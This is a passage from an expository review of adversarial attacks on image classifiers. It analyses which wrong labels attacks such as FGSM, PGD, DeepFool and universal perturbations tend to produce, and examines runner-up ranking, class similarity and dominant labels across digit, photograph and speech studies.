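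| Step size ε | A (3ε − 3) | B (4ε − 3) | C (8ε − 7) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 | True class |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | B |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | C |

FGSM does not produce A at any step size. C has almost no influence on the direction of the step, but its logit rises twice as fast as B's, so C becomes the predicted class once ε exceeds 1. At the distance of 0.875 given in the first table, C's logit only equals that of the true class, and B's is already higher than both. The distance formula is exact for the nearest class, but for the others it may understate the change needed to produce the label.

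Taking the sign of the gradient also affects which wrong class the attack reaches. The gradient itself is largest in the first pixel, where A has all its weight. A Euclidean step along the gradient would reach A at a distance of 1.09, only slightly more than the shortest possible.

Something similar may have happened in the FGSM test by Wei and colleagues, where the image of a 1 was classified as a 7 at strength 0.1 and as an 8 at 0.2. If the logits changed linearly, the score for 7 passed the score for 1 first, and then the score for 8, which was rising faster, passed both. In that case, 7 couldn't regain the lead at higher strengths, because two straight lines cross only once. Trying a few more strengths along the same direction would test this prediction.

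Wei and colleagues also aimed FGSM at each wrong label for a 1, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05. The label 8 first appeared at 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3. The attack never produced 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9. The order of 7 and 8 differs from the untargeted result, but both results can be right because each target has its own gradient and therefore its own direction.

A large single step favours labels whose scores rise quickly in the direction of the step, even if their boundaries aren't the closest. This could be why three labels account for most of the errors in the FGSM digit matrix. If so, lowering ε on the same network should reduce those labels' share of the errors.

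Attack strength also affects which wrong labels photographs receive. In *Almost for Free*, 39.1% of successful filter attacks on a ResNet (a common design for photographs) ended in "window screen" when the distortion was small. With a larger distortion, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%, and the two distortion levels shared none of their five most common labels. These results don't isolate the effect of step size, though, because each distortion level had its own filters.

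### Steps, losses and stopping rules

In the four-pixel example, the label PGD produces depends on when it stops. Suppose it starts from the original image, takes very small steps and has a maximum-norm budget of 1.2. Every step raises all four pixels, so the image enters B's region when the change reaches 0.75. An attack that stops at the first error produces B, while one that uses the whole budget produces C.

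Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, provide indirect evidence that continuing an attack past the first error can change which wrong label a network gives. They used a record of earlier attacks to guess the network's original label from the wrong one. For an untargeted version of FGSM on photographs of places, they guessed correctly 15.80% of the time. When the attack had to make the network give the wrong label a probability above 90%, their success rate fell to 8.29%. They suggest that the attack can't always reach that confidence in the class it would otherwise produce, so it ends in another. They also found that DeepFool ended in the runner-up class more often than FGSM did, as expected, since DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary.

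The loss function can matter as much as the stopping rule. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, compare cross-entropy with the margin loss:

L = −z_y + max_{j≠y} zⱼ

All the wrong classes contribute to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Of the wrong classes, only the one with the highest score contributes to the gradient of the margin loss, so this gradient changes whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one.

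In the four-pixel example, A and B start with equal logits, so the random starting point determines which one the margin loss targets. With a budget of 0.8, if the start favours A, the attack raises only the first pixel, and A's logit ends 0.6 below the true class's. The attack fails, although it could have reached B. At least half of all random starts fail this way, whereas with cross-entropy every start ends in B. With a budget of 1.2, the starts that favour A end in A. At this budget, the attacker could therefore obtain A, B or C by changing only the loss, the start and the stopping rule.

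Gowal and colleagues measured how often this problem occurs in random linear classifiers with three classes. They gave PGD two random starts and considered only cases where some permitted perturbation would cause an error. PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, attacks each wrong class separately by raising its logit relative to the true class's. They proved that it always finds the strongest attack on a linear classifier if the set of permitted images is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted images stays inside the set. The usual norm limits on perturbation size satisfy this condition.

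Results on real networks were mixed. With the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On an adversarially trained digit network, PGD lowered accuracy slightly more, to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network was nearly linear around its images and the digit network was not. The linear account may therefore describe some adversarially trained networks well and others poorly.

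The choice of loss can matter even more when the attacker can't see the gradient. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied attacks that try random changes to ImageNet photographs and observe only the network's scores. They argue that when the loss depends only on the true class's probability, as cross-entropy does, the image drifts between wrong classes without settling on one. Against a ResNet-50, one such attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. When the cross-entropy attack switched early to targeting the leading wrong class, it succeeded on 98.0%.

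Their description of the wrong classes as interchangeable under cross-entropy is too strong, since the derivation above shows that likelier classes get more weight in the gradient. But ImageNet has 999 wrong labels, and the small weights of the others can add up to more than the runner-up's. If the runner-up has a probability of 2% and the other 998 wrong labels share 8%, those 998 get four-fifths of the weight on wrong classes.

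Tariolle and Yger also tested whether any fixed target would help. A random target lowered the success rate from 81% to 53% for the same kind of attack and from 43% to 14% for another. Targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered image worked almost as well as waiting to see which class took the lead. This fits the geometric account, because a class with a small margin will often have a nearby boundary. However, these success rates don't show how often the untargeted attacks ended in the runner-up class.

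### Why the nearest boundary is where it is

The geometry of decision boundaries is consistent with the pattern among attacked 1s, 2s and 8s, which a single similarity score for each pair of digits could not explain. Two classes share one boundary, but images on one side can lie closer to it than images on the other, and each class also has boundaries with other classes that may be nearer. For example, many 9s could be close to the boundary with 7 while most 7s are far from it.

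Part of this explanation is true by definition, because an attack that finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label must cross the nearest boundary. To test the explanation, researchers would have to estimate the distances to the boundaries before the attack. They could calculate the margins and gradient differences on unaltered digits, divide each margin by the norm of its gradient difference, using the norm that suits the perturbation budget, and predict the class with the smallest result. If the explanation is right, this prediction should be more accurate than choosing the runner-up, which ignores the gradient differences. The digit studies described earlier don't report this comparison.

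Even an accurate prediction wouldn't explain why training put the boundary there. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) partly explains this for linear classifiers with two classes. If the average images of the two classes are close together, any linear classifier that separates the classes accurately can't have a distant boundary, however it was trained, so a small perturbation can easily fool it.

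Training can still influence where the boundary lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that, when a linear classifier can separate the data without errors, the classifier that tolerates the largest perturbation is also the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights, provided that the norms for perturbations and weights correspond. A training method that favours small weights in one norm therefore tends to keep the boundary away from the data in the corresponding norm, but not necessarily in others. This may be related to Burkard and Lagesse's finding that changing the optimizer altered the average distance to the wrong digits. But these results for linear classifiers don't explain why a network trained on ten digits would place the boundary with 5 closer to most 3s than the boundary with 8.

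## Photographs: runner-up labels and similar classes

If an untargeted attack tends to cross a nearby boundary, the network's scores for the unaltered image should help predict the wrong label. Photographs are a better test of this than digits because their datasets have hundreds of classes, so a random guess would almost never be right. Researchers have tried predicting the wrong label from the classes the network ranks just below its first choice, and from the classes most similar to the true one in meaning or appearance.

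### Where the wrong label stood before the attack

Li and colleagues used untargeted FGSM and DeepFool to attack three networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then checked where the network had ranked each wrong label for the unaltered photograph.

| Attack | Network | 2nd (runner-up) | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | AlexNet | 29.90% | 13.82% | 8.54% | 5.98% | 58.24% |
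| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.85% | 16.68% | 9.35% | 6.50% | 70.38% |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.10% | 17.02% | 9.61% | 6.14% | 73.87% |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.40% | 13.83% | 4.68% | 2.77% | 97.14% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.11% | 17.11% | 5.26% | 5.26% | 94.74% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.79% | 18.42% | 5.26% | 2.63% | 92.10% |

If the images were spread evenly over the 364 other labels, the runner-up would get 0.27% of them. Its share under FGSM on ResNet-50 is about 150 times that, but still less than half. About a quarter of the FGSM images ended up with labels outside the top five.

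The DeepFool figures for ResNet-50 may come from very few photographs. All of them are multiples of 1/38 (65.79% is 25/38, and 18.42% is 7/38), which would be very unlikely in a sample of thousands. With 38 images, the sampling error on the runner-up's share would be about eight percentage points. The ResNet-18 figures also fit multiples of 1/76. Separately, the four AlexNet shares add up to 94.68%, not the printed 97.14%. These problems are too small to explain the gap between DeepFool and FGSM, but they mean that the differences between the three DeepFool rows tell us little.

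These rankings start from the network's original label, whether or not it was correct. ResNet-50 misclassified 45.75% of the unaltered photographs, and it ranked the correct label second to fifth for about two-thirds of those. When the runner-up is the correct label, an attack that moves the photograph to the runner-up corrects the mistake. After FGSM, the network labeled 16.72% of the photographs correctly, probably including some that the attack had corrected in this way.

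*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) avoided that complication by attacking only photographs that the network had classified correctly, 10,000 of them from ImageNet. On all four networks, DeepFool almost always swapped the top two labels, and the original label never fell below third place. PGD pushed it much further down. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far an attack demotes the original label, DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network, while PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83. Because DeepFool stops at the boundary and PGD can continue well past it, the network's ranking of labels for the unaltered image is a less reliable guide to PGD's wrong labels.

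### Working back from the wrong label

If attacks favour certain wrong labels, the wrong label should also give away something about the original one. Li and colleagues call this the reversibility of an attack. Their method needs a record of earlier attacks on the same network. For each wrong label j, they collect the images that ended there, and average the probabilities that the network gave those images before the attack:

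pⱼ(k) = (1/D + Σ p(k | x)) / (1 + nⱼ)

D is the number of classes, nⱼ is the number of recorded images that ended in j, and the sum runs over those images. When a new attacked image gets the label j, the method guesses the class k with the highest average. Suppose 99 recorded digits ended as 5s, and the network had been certain that 70 of them were 3s. The average for 3 is then (0.1 + 70) / 100, or 70.1%, and the method guesses 3. The 1/D term matters only when few or no recorded images ended in j.

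On MNIST digits under FGSM, the method recovered the network's original label 40.15% of the time. Random guessing among the nine other digits would succeed 11.11% of the time.

The two digit matrices given earlier show roughly how well the true digit can be guessed from the wrong label. Guessing the digit that supplied the most images to each wrong label would be right for about 37% of the images in the PGD matrix of Zheng and colleagues, and for about 25% in the FGSM matrix of Wei and colleagues, where 8 and 5 receive images from many different digits. Wrong labels can therefore be easy to predict from the true digit even when the true digit is hard to recover from the wrong label. For example, if an attack turned every other digit into an 8, its wrong labels would be perfectly predictable, but the label 8 would give no information about which of those digits the image originally showed.

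On the scene photographs, recovery was harder because there were more classes to choose from. For ResNet-50, it succeeded 16.30% of the time under FGSM and 18.68% under DeepFool. The method uses only the final label, which carries less information than the network's ranking of classes for each photograph. As a control, Li and colleagues also ran a targeted version of FGSM that aimed each photograph at a randomly chosen class. Recovery fell to 0.31%, close to the 0.27% expected by chance, so the method depends on the attack's tendency to produce some labels more than others. When the attack instead targeted the class the network ranked least likely, recovery was 6.04%, because the least likely class also depends on what the photograph shows.

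Recovery gets worse when the attacker requires a confident wrong answer. On AlexNet it fell from 15.80% to 8.29%, and most of that drop came at the lowest threshold, where requiring a probability above 60% cut recovery to 10.34%. Without any requirement, the wrong label's average probability was only 48%, so even the 60% threshold forces the attack to keep changing many images after they are first misclassified, which may move them into another class.

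### Dogs that become other dogs

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* tests both kinds of forecast on the same images. It starts with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly and makes 289,244 adversarial images from them. There are about 15 adversarial images per photograph, so they are far from independent.

They are also by-products of targeted attacks. The attacker used either PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack to alter a photograph so that one network would assign it a chosen class, then ran a different network on the result. The image counted if the second network's label was neither the true class nor the chosen one. The second network's gradient was therefore not used to alter the image. The PGD budget was also large, at 38/255, which is 19 times what Zheng and colleagues allowed on faces. An untargeted attack run directly on the second network could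 produce a different mix of labels.

Of these images, 71.1% received a label that the second network had ranked from second to fifth on the unaltered photograph, and 59.6% received one it had ranked second or third. If the new labels were spread evenly across the other classes, these figures would be 0.4% and 0.2%. The text gives the second-to-fifth count as 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total. A count of 205,717 would give 71.1%, so one mistyped digit may explain the mismatch.

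To measure similarity, the study uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning and from which ImageNet took its classes. The study sorts the classes into groups, such as birds or buildings, and counts how often an attacked image's wrong label is in the same group as its original class. This is more likely to happen by chance in larger groups. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, a group of n classes would keep (n − 1)/999 of its images, which is the baseline in the table below.

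| Group of the true class | Classes | Baseline | Stayed in the group | Multiple of baseline | Landed in the clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 6.6 | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 12 | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 4.2% | 58.6% | 14 | 80.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 2.5% | 38.6% | 15 | 74.1% |
| Buildings | 14 | 1.3% | 19.3% | 15 | 76.5% |
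| Felines | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 43 | 75.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 | 63.8% |

Dogs have the most striking percentage but only the second-lowest multiple of the baseline. Because there are 130 canine classes, a wrong label for a dog is much more likely to be another canine by chance than a wrong label for a cat is to be another feline. Felines have the highest multiple of the groups shown.

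The last column varies far less than the column for staying in the group. Mechanisms are the clearest case. WordNet groups these 12 classes by what the objects do, and attacked images almost never stayed among them, yet 63.8% still landed in the clean top five. So at least 62.2% of the attacked images went to a top-five class outside the group. For mechanisms, the network's clean ranking predicts the wrong label far better than similarity of meaning, which is almost no help.

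The dogs show the opposite gap. Only 15.4% of them left the canine group, but 24.3% received a label outside the clean top five, so at least 8.9% must have been relabeled as canines that the network had ranked sixth or lower. Those are more than a third of the dogs with labels outside the top five, against a baseline of about 13%. Similarity therefore still helps predict the wrong label when it is outside the top five. But the network probably ranks other dogs just below the top five too, so a longer list from the same ranking might predict these labels equally well.

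The seven networks include two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another instead of scanning the image with convolutional filters. Their rankings of the clean image predicted the wrong label less well. For animals, 86.8% of the wrong labels on AlexNet were in the clean top five, compared with 55.6% on the smaller transformer, ViT-Base, and 62.0% on the larger, ViT-Large. Class similarity remained a good predictor for dogs, as attacked dog images received canine labels slightly more often on the transformers (85.7% and 88.4%) than on AlexNet (81.7%). No breakdown of this kind appears to exist for later designs.

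### When meaning and appearance disagree

Classes that are close in meaning often look alike, but not always. Mopuri and colleagues measured the two separately. For meaning they used the Wu–Palmer score, which looks at how far down the WordNet hierarchy two words share a path. It is twice the depth of their closest common ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. For appearance they used the network's last layer, where each class i has a list of weights Wᵢ, and took the cosine of the angle between two lists:

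Vis(i, j) = Wᵢ·Wⱼ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

On GoogLeNet, one of the networks tested, 95% of class pairs score below 0.1 for similarity in appearance, and 95% score below 0.7 for similarity in meaning. Brain coral and jackfruit, which both have a bumpy, folded surface, score 0.23 for appearance but only 0.46 for meaning. DeepFool changed the label from one to the other, which was already the runner-up before the attack. It also changed yurt to alp (0.137 for appearance) and eggnog to mixing bowl (0.25). Yurts have a mountain-like outline and often stand in open landscape, and eggnog usually comes in a bowl.

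Mopuri and colleagues say that such cases are uncommon and that the top-ranked labels are generally close in both appearance and meaning. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples can show that labels are sometimes close in appearance rather than meaning, but not how often this happens.

A deeper problem with comparing the two forecasts is that their measure of appearance is defined by the same weights that produce the logits, and so the ranking. A high score means that the network treats two classes alike, but not necessarily because they look alike. The scores varied little across the four networks, which suggests that the scores reflect something in the photographs, but all four networks had learned from the same photographs.

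### Whether people see the wrong label

People can judge likeness without using a network's weights. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran an untargeted attack of up to ten small steps on a ResNet-101, using photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each altered photograph and the network's wrong label to five people, and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the successful attacks.

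Many of these labels probably described something in the photograph. For example, a jeep that became an "ambulance" had a red cross on it. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several objects. Stock and Cisse also asked the same question about the network's ordinary mistakes, and for about 58% of them, at least four in five people accepted the label. About a fifth of the wrong labels from attacks are defensible, a much smaller share than for ordinary mistakes.

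Agreement rose to 30.80% when people saw only the parts of the image that counted most towards the wrong label. Hiding the rest of the photograph also hides much of the evidence for the correct label, so the higher figure is hard to interpret. Neither version had a control in which people judged a random wrong label, or the same label beside the unaltered photograph. The second control would show how much the perturbation contributed.

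In other studies, people chose between labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 100 attacked digits from Papernot and colleagues and asked which digit, other than the obvious one, a machine had seen. They report that 89% of the participants did better than chance, but a participant could do so by a very small margin. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the answers and found that people picked the network's label 16% of the time on average, against 11.11% for guessing.

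How often people choose the network's label also depends on the alternatives they are given. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on ten patterns that look meaningless to humans but that a network labels with over 99% confidence. When the alternatives were three random labels, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives were three labels that shared a visible feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve, they chose it only 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People could tell roughly what kind of object the network's label referred to, but could hardly ever identify the specific object.

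In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side. The first was altered towards a wrong class, such as "cat", and the second towards a different one, such as "truck". People had unlimited time to choose which looked more like a cat. The original photograph's likeness to a cat couldn't favour either version, because both showed the same scene. People chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about roughly six percentage points more often than chance, with changes of between 2 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. The perturbation itself therefore carries a faint trace of the wrong class that people can detect. These were targeted attacks, and the wrong classes needn't have been similar to the true one.

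The trace gets stronger when the attacked network is more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In a small test with people, they found that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the attacked images.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated images of curves that either cross themselves or don't, so a computer can check the true class after any change. To estimate how close each curve was to the other class, they searched for small changes that altered its true class. This gives an upper limit on the curve's distance from the true boundary. After training on 66 million curves, their network was 98.75% accurate. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on borderline curves. The smallest change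 tried altered the true class of 53% of the misclassified curves, compared with 6% of all curves. PGD cut accuracy to 12.86% and succeeded on curves at every estimated distance, including many with an obvious loop. When Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, the attacks that still worked were mostly on borderline curves.

That experiment had only two classes, so it can't show which of several wrong labels an attack would produce. But it does show that an attack on an ordinary network can succeed even when the image doesn't truly resemble the other class. For photographs, then, how similar two classes look to people is a doubtful guide to how close they are inside the network, at least without some form of robust training.

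Even adversarially trained networks don't always categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four such ImageNet networks, including the newer designs ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The four had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because exactly one of the two networks matched the person's choice on every picture. The results for 17 other robust networks are better evidence, because those networks weren't used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of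 the time.

### Separating ranking from similarity

The runner-up and similar-class forecasts overlap because a class whose last-layer weights resemble those of the true class will usually rank high among the model's predictions. Hou and colleagues found that attacked images of cats tend to be labelled as dogs, and they attribute this uneven pattern to similarity between the classes' weights. But if an attacked image of a beagle is labelled "basset hound", and that label was the runner-up before the attack, the result supports both forecasts equally.

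Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, came close to varying similarity alone. They used WordNet or a language model to choose targets from the class names, so every photograph of a class got the same target regardless of the network's prediction. Against EfficientNetV2-B0, a fairly recent convolutional network, FGSM reached the target most similar in WordNet for 27% of the photographs and the least similar for 2%. PGD reached both essentially every time. Similarity therefore makes a label easier for a weak attack to reach, while a strong attack can reach almost any label. FGSM changed the label of about nine in ten photographs with either target, so most of them ended in a class other than the target.

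The experiment does not include the rank of each target on the unaltered photograph, so the similar targets may have been easy only because they already ranked high.

Researchers could separate the effects of runner-up labels and class similarity by attacking photographs of a single class, such as beagles. Any measure of similarity between classes gives the same prediction for every beagle, but the network's runner-up label varies by photograph. It may be "basset hound" for one beagle and "studio couch" for another that is lying on a sofa. If untargeted attacks change the label to "studio couch" more often for the second beagle than for the first, the network's ranking helps predict the wrong label in a way that class similarity can't. To test whether similarity matters when the ranking is held fixed, researchers could match beagle photographs whose runner-ups trail the top label by the same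 margin, and check whether attacks produce the runner-up more often when it is another dog than when it is furniture.

With enough images, one model could make both comparisons at once. For an image with true class y, it would give each wrong class j the probability

P(j) = exp(−a·mⱼ + b·sⱼ + cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−a·mₖ + b·sₖ + cₖ)

where mⱼ is the margin against j on the unaltered image, sⱼ is the similarity between y and j, and the sum runs over all the wrong classes. The constant cⱼ allows for labels that turn up often whatever the true class is. Researchers would estimate a, b and the constants on some photographs and test the forecasts on others. If leaving out b made the forecasts no worse, similarity would add nothing to what the ranking already contains. The similarity scores would have to come from outside the network, from WordNet or from people, because scores computed from its weights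 would partly measure the margin again. Replacing each margin with the estimated distance to the boundary would test the geometric account on the same data.

Even if b were near zero, similarity between classes could still explain the ranking, because the network may have learned to rank similar-looking classes together. Altering the photographs would test the cause more directly. Pasting a sofa beside a beagle raises the rank of "studio couch" without making beagles any more like couches. If attacks on the altered photographs then produced the label "studio couch" more often, the change in ranking would be responsible.

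## Perturbations that send many classes to one label

Some attacks send images of many unrelated classes to the same wrong label, which similarity to the true class would not predict. The clearest cases involve universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors when added to most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from DeepFool, the attack that moves an image across its nearest estimated boundary:

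1. Start with an empty pattern, v, and take an image x from a sample.
2. If the network still gives x + v the same label as x, use DeepFool to find a small extra change that alters the label.
3. Add that change to v. If v now exceeds the perturbation budget, project it back.
4. Move on to the next image, and go through the sample repeatedly until v changes the label of enough images.

The attacker built the patterns from a sample of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255 on the change to each pixel value. The patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the validation photographs, depending on the network, though the attacker had not used any validation photographs to build them.

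No step of the method specifies a wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph had separate pieces, and within each piece most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called a dominant label.

The separate pieces are unsurprising, because each class has at most one outgoing arrow and 1,000 arrows drawn at random would also form about four pieces. The real graph is unusual in how many arrows end at the same few labels. With random arrows, the label with the most arrows would typically receive only five or six.

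### How much one label can take

Later studies measured the dominant label's share. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, found that one pattern made VGG16 label 90.1% of all validation photographs "brain coral". Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, attacked nine networks, including three vision transformers. The most common label took between 35.2% of the photographs (AlexNet) and 93.5% (VGG19). An even split would give each label 0.1%. When they gave each of the nine networks the perturbation alone, it chose the same label that dominated the attacked photographs.

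Dominance depends heavily on how the attacker computes the pattern. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on VGG19. The original algorithm sent 15.7% of images to its most common label, and two methods that train a network to generate perturbations sent 8.1% and 1.6%. All three change the labels of roughly 80% of images, so a universal perturbation can change most labels without producing a strongly dominant one. Their own method sent 92.9% of images to one label, but it explicitly rewards patterns that make the network respond to the combined image as it does to the pattern alone. The two patterns that favoured brain coral on VGG16 are more surprising, because their objectives only push the network's response away from its response to the original photograph.

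The filter attack in *Almost for Free* also produces dominant labels, although its perturbation differs from image to image. For each pixel, a 5-by-5 filter computes a weighted sum of the surrounding pixels, using the same weights for every photograph, and the attacker adds the result to the image. With the weaker filter, which typically changed pixels by about 8 brightness levels, "window screen" accounted for 39.1% of the successful attacks and the next label for only 1.6%. With the stronger one, at about 25 levels, "swing" accounted for 20.1% and "mountain bike" for 10.4%.

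At the weaker setting, the other common labels were "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket". Like window screens, these objects have thin, repeated lines, so the filter may have added a mesh-like texture. This is only a guess from a list of five labels, and the labels at the stronger setting share no obvious feature.

### Large regions or strong features

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) proposed instead that a universal perturbation carries strong features of its own, and that the image it is added to acts like background noise.

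Two experiments count against the simple idea that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. In the 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues replaced the universal perturbation with random noise. The noise changed the label of 42.7% of the photographs, but VGG16 labelled only 50 of the 50,000 "brain coral", about as many as there are real photographs of brain coral in the set. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) tested a network that recognizes spoken commands on a million random sounds. The network classified all of them as "silence", which was never a dominant label in the paper's attacks.

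However, random inputs are a poor test of which labels lie near real images. VGG16 takes about 150,000 pixel values, so a random perturbation moves an image along any particular direction by only about 1/390 of the perturbation's length. The region labeled brain coral could therefore be close to most photographs in one shared direction, and random noise would almost never reach it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence for such shared directions. They collected the small perturbations that DeepFool produced for many photographs and identified the 100 directions that best described them. A random combination of those directions changed the label of 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an ordinary random perturbation of the same length. They didn't report which labels those photographs received, so the result explains why one pattern can fool many images but not why the images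 end up in one class.

Evidence for strong features comes from the 2020 study, in which Zhang and colleagues compared VGG19's logits for a photograph, a perturbation and the two combined. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the combined logits were almost uncorrelated with the photograph's and strongly correlated with the perturbation's. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph, but less clearly. The 2021 study found that the photograph had more influence than the perturbation on the first few layers of VGG16, and less on the deeper ones. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that targeted universal perturbations sharply lower the entropy of a network's layers, and interprets this as the prediction of the target becoming certain earlier.

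Both explanations predict that a network will give the perturbation alone the dominant label, so this result is weaker support than it seems. A perturbation alone is the same as a perturbation added to a blank image. If a label is easy to reach from most images in that direction, it may well be easy to reach from a blank one too.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides more independent evidence, though only for targeted attacks. When magnified, its universal perturbations contained patches that people could recognize, such as birds and dogs' heads, and the most recognizable patches were the most effective on their own. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted, as a picture of an object would.

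Vadillo and colleagues came closest to testing the cause. Without using any recordings, they designed perturbations for the speech network to classify confidently as a chosen class. When they added these perturbations to real recordings, between 83% and 96% of the resulting errors went to the chosen class, for each of the twelve classes. Putting a class's features into the perturbation was therefore enough to make that class dominant. The perturbations for "left" and "unknown" fooled the network most often, on 33% and 30% of recordings, compared with 17% for "yes". "Left" and "unknown" were also the labels that dominated most often in untargeted attacks.

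A separate experiment prevented the untargeted algorithm from moving towards "left". "Unknown" then became the most common wrong label for nine of ten perturbations. With "unknown" excluded too, the most common wrong label was "up" for seven perturbations, "right" for two and "go" for one. This network evidently has several labels that can become dominant, and the algorithm usually finds the most effective one available.

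The dominant label also depends on the images used to compute the perturbation, so dominance is not a fixed property of one label's region. With the 2021 patterns of Ye and colleagues, VGG16's dominant label was "sock", "church" or "brain coral", depending on the images. In their work, VGG19's dominant label was "common iguana", but it was "brain coral" with the pattern from *FG-UAP*. Zhang and colleagues could change VGG16's dominant label by switching the single class whose photographs they used to compute the perturbation.

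Some labels are still easier to reach than others. When Ye and colleagues aimed universal perturbations at ten random labels on VGG16, between 73% and 84% of the photographs received the chosen label, compared with 94% for brain coral. They link universal perturbations to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to give nearly identical last-layer values to images of the same class. This could explain why one perturbation moves a whole class together, but not why it moves a thousand different classes to the same label.

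A better test would be to draw many random perturbations from the shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identified, and record for each one the most common wrong label and the label the network gives to the perturbation alone. If one label occupies most of the space around real images in those directions, it should be the most common wrong label for most draws, even when the network classifies the perturbation itself as something else. If the perturbation's own features determine the wrong label, the most common one should change from draw to draw and match the perturbation's label.

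### Whether per-image attacks do the same

An ordinary untargeted attack computes a new perturbation for every image, so each perturbation only has to work on one image. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made by PGD for a single image behaved differently from universal ones. The attacked image's logits correlated only weakly with those for the perturbation alone and still resembled those for the original photograph. The perturbation seems to form features of the wrong class only in combination with the image it was made for. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that moving a per-image perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced the success of targeted attacks to chance.

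One-step attacks may act more like universal perturbations than iterative attacks do. On handwritten digits, the labels 8 and 5 made up 54% of the errors under FGSM but 29% under PGD. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that FGSM perturbations for different digits lie mostly along a few shared directions, and that these align with a universal perturbation. If FGSM pushes most digits in similar directions, it could send many of them to the same labels. The study doesn't count the wrong labels, so this is an inference. Researchers could test it by adding the FGSM perturbation computed for a 4 to images of 7s and checking whether the network still labels them as 8s.

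### Separating a label's pull from the effect of a pair

A dominant label and a preference for similar classes can appear in the same matrix. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Radji, 2022) repeated the original experiment on a dataset with 20 classes. Some labels attracted images from many classes, but the matrix also showed strong links within categories, such as between cats and dogs.

To separate the two effects, one can give each label j a single weight, wⱼ, that measures its general pull. The weights sum to 1. If nothing else mattered, the share of errors from source class i that went to j would be

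q(j | i) = wⱼ / (1 − wᵢ)

The division is needed because an image of class i can't be misclassified as i. This is the model proposed for photographs in the previous section, without the margin and similarity terms. The weights are chosen so that each label's predicted total over all source classes equals its observed total. The pair effect is the observed share divided by the predicted share. A value above 1 means the label is more common for that source class than expected from its general pull.

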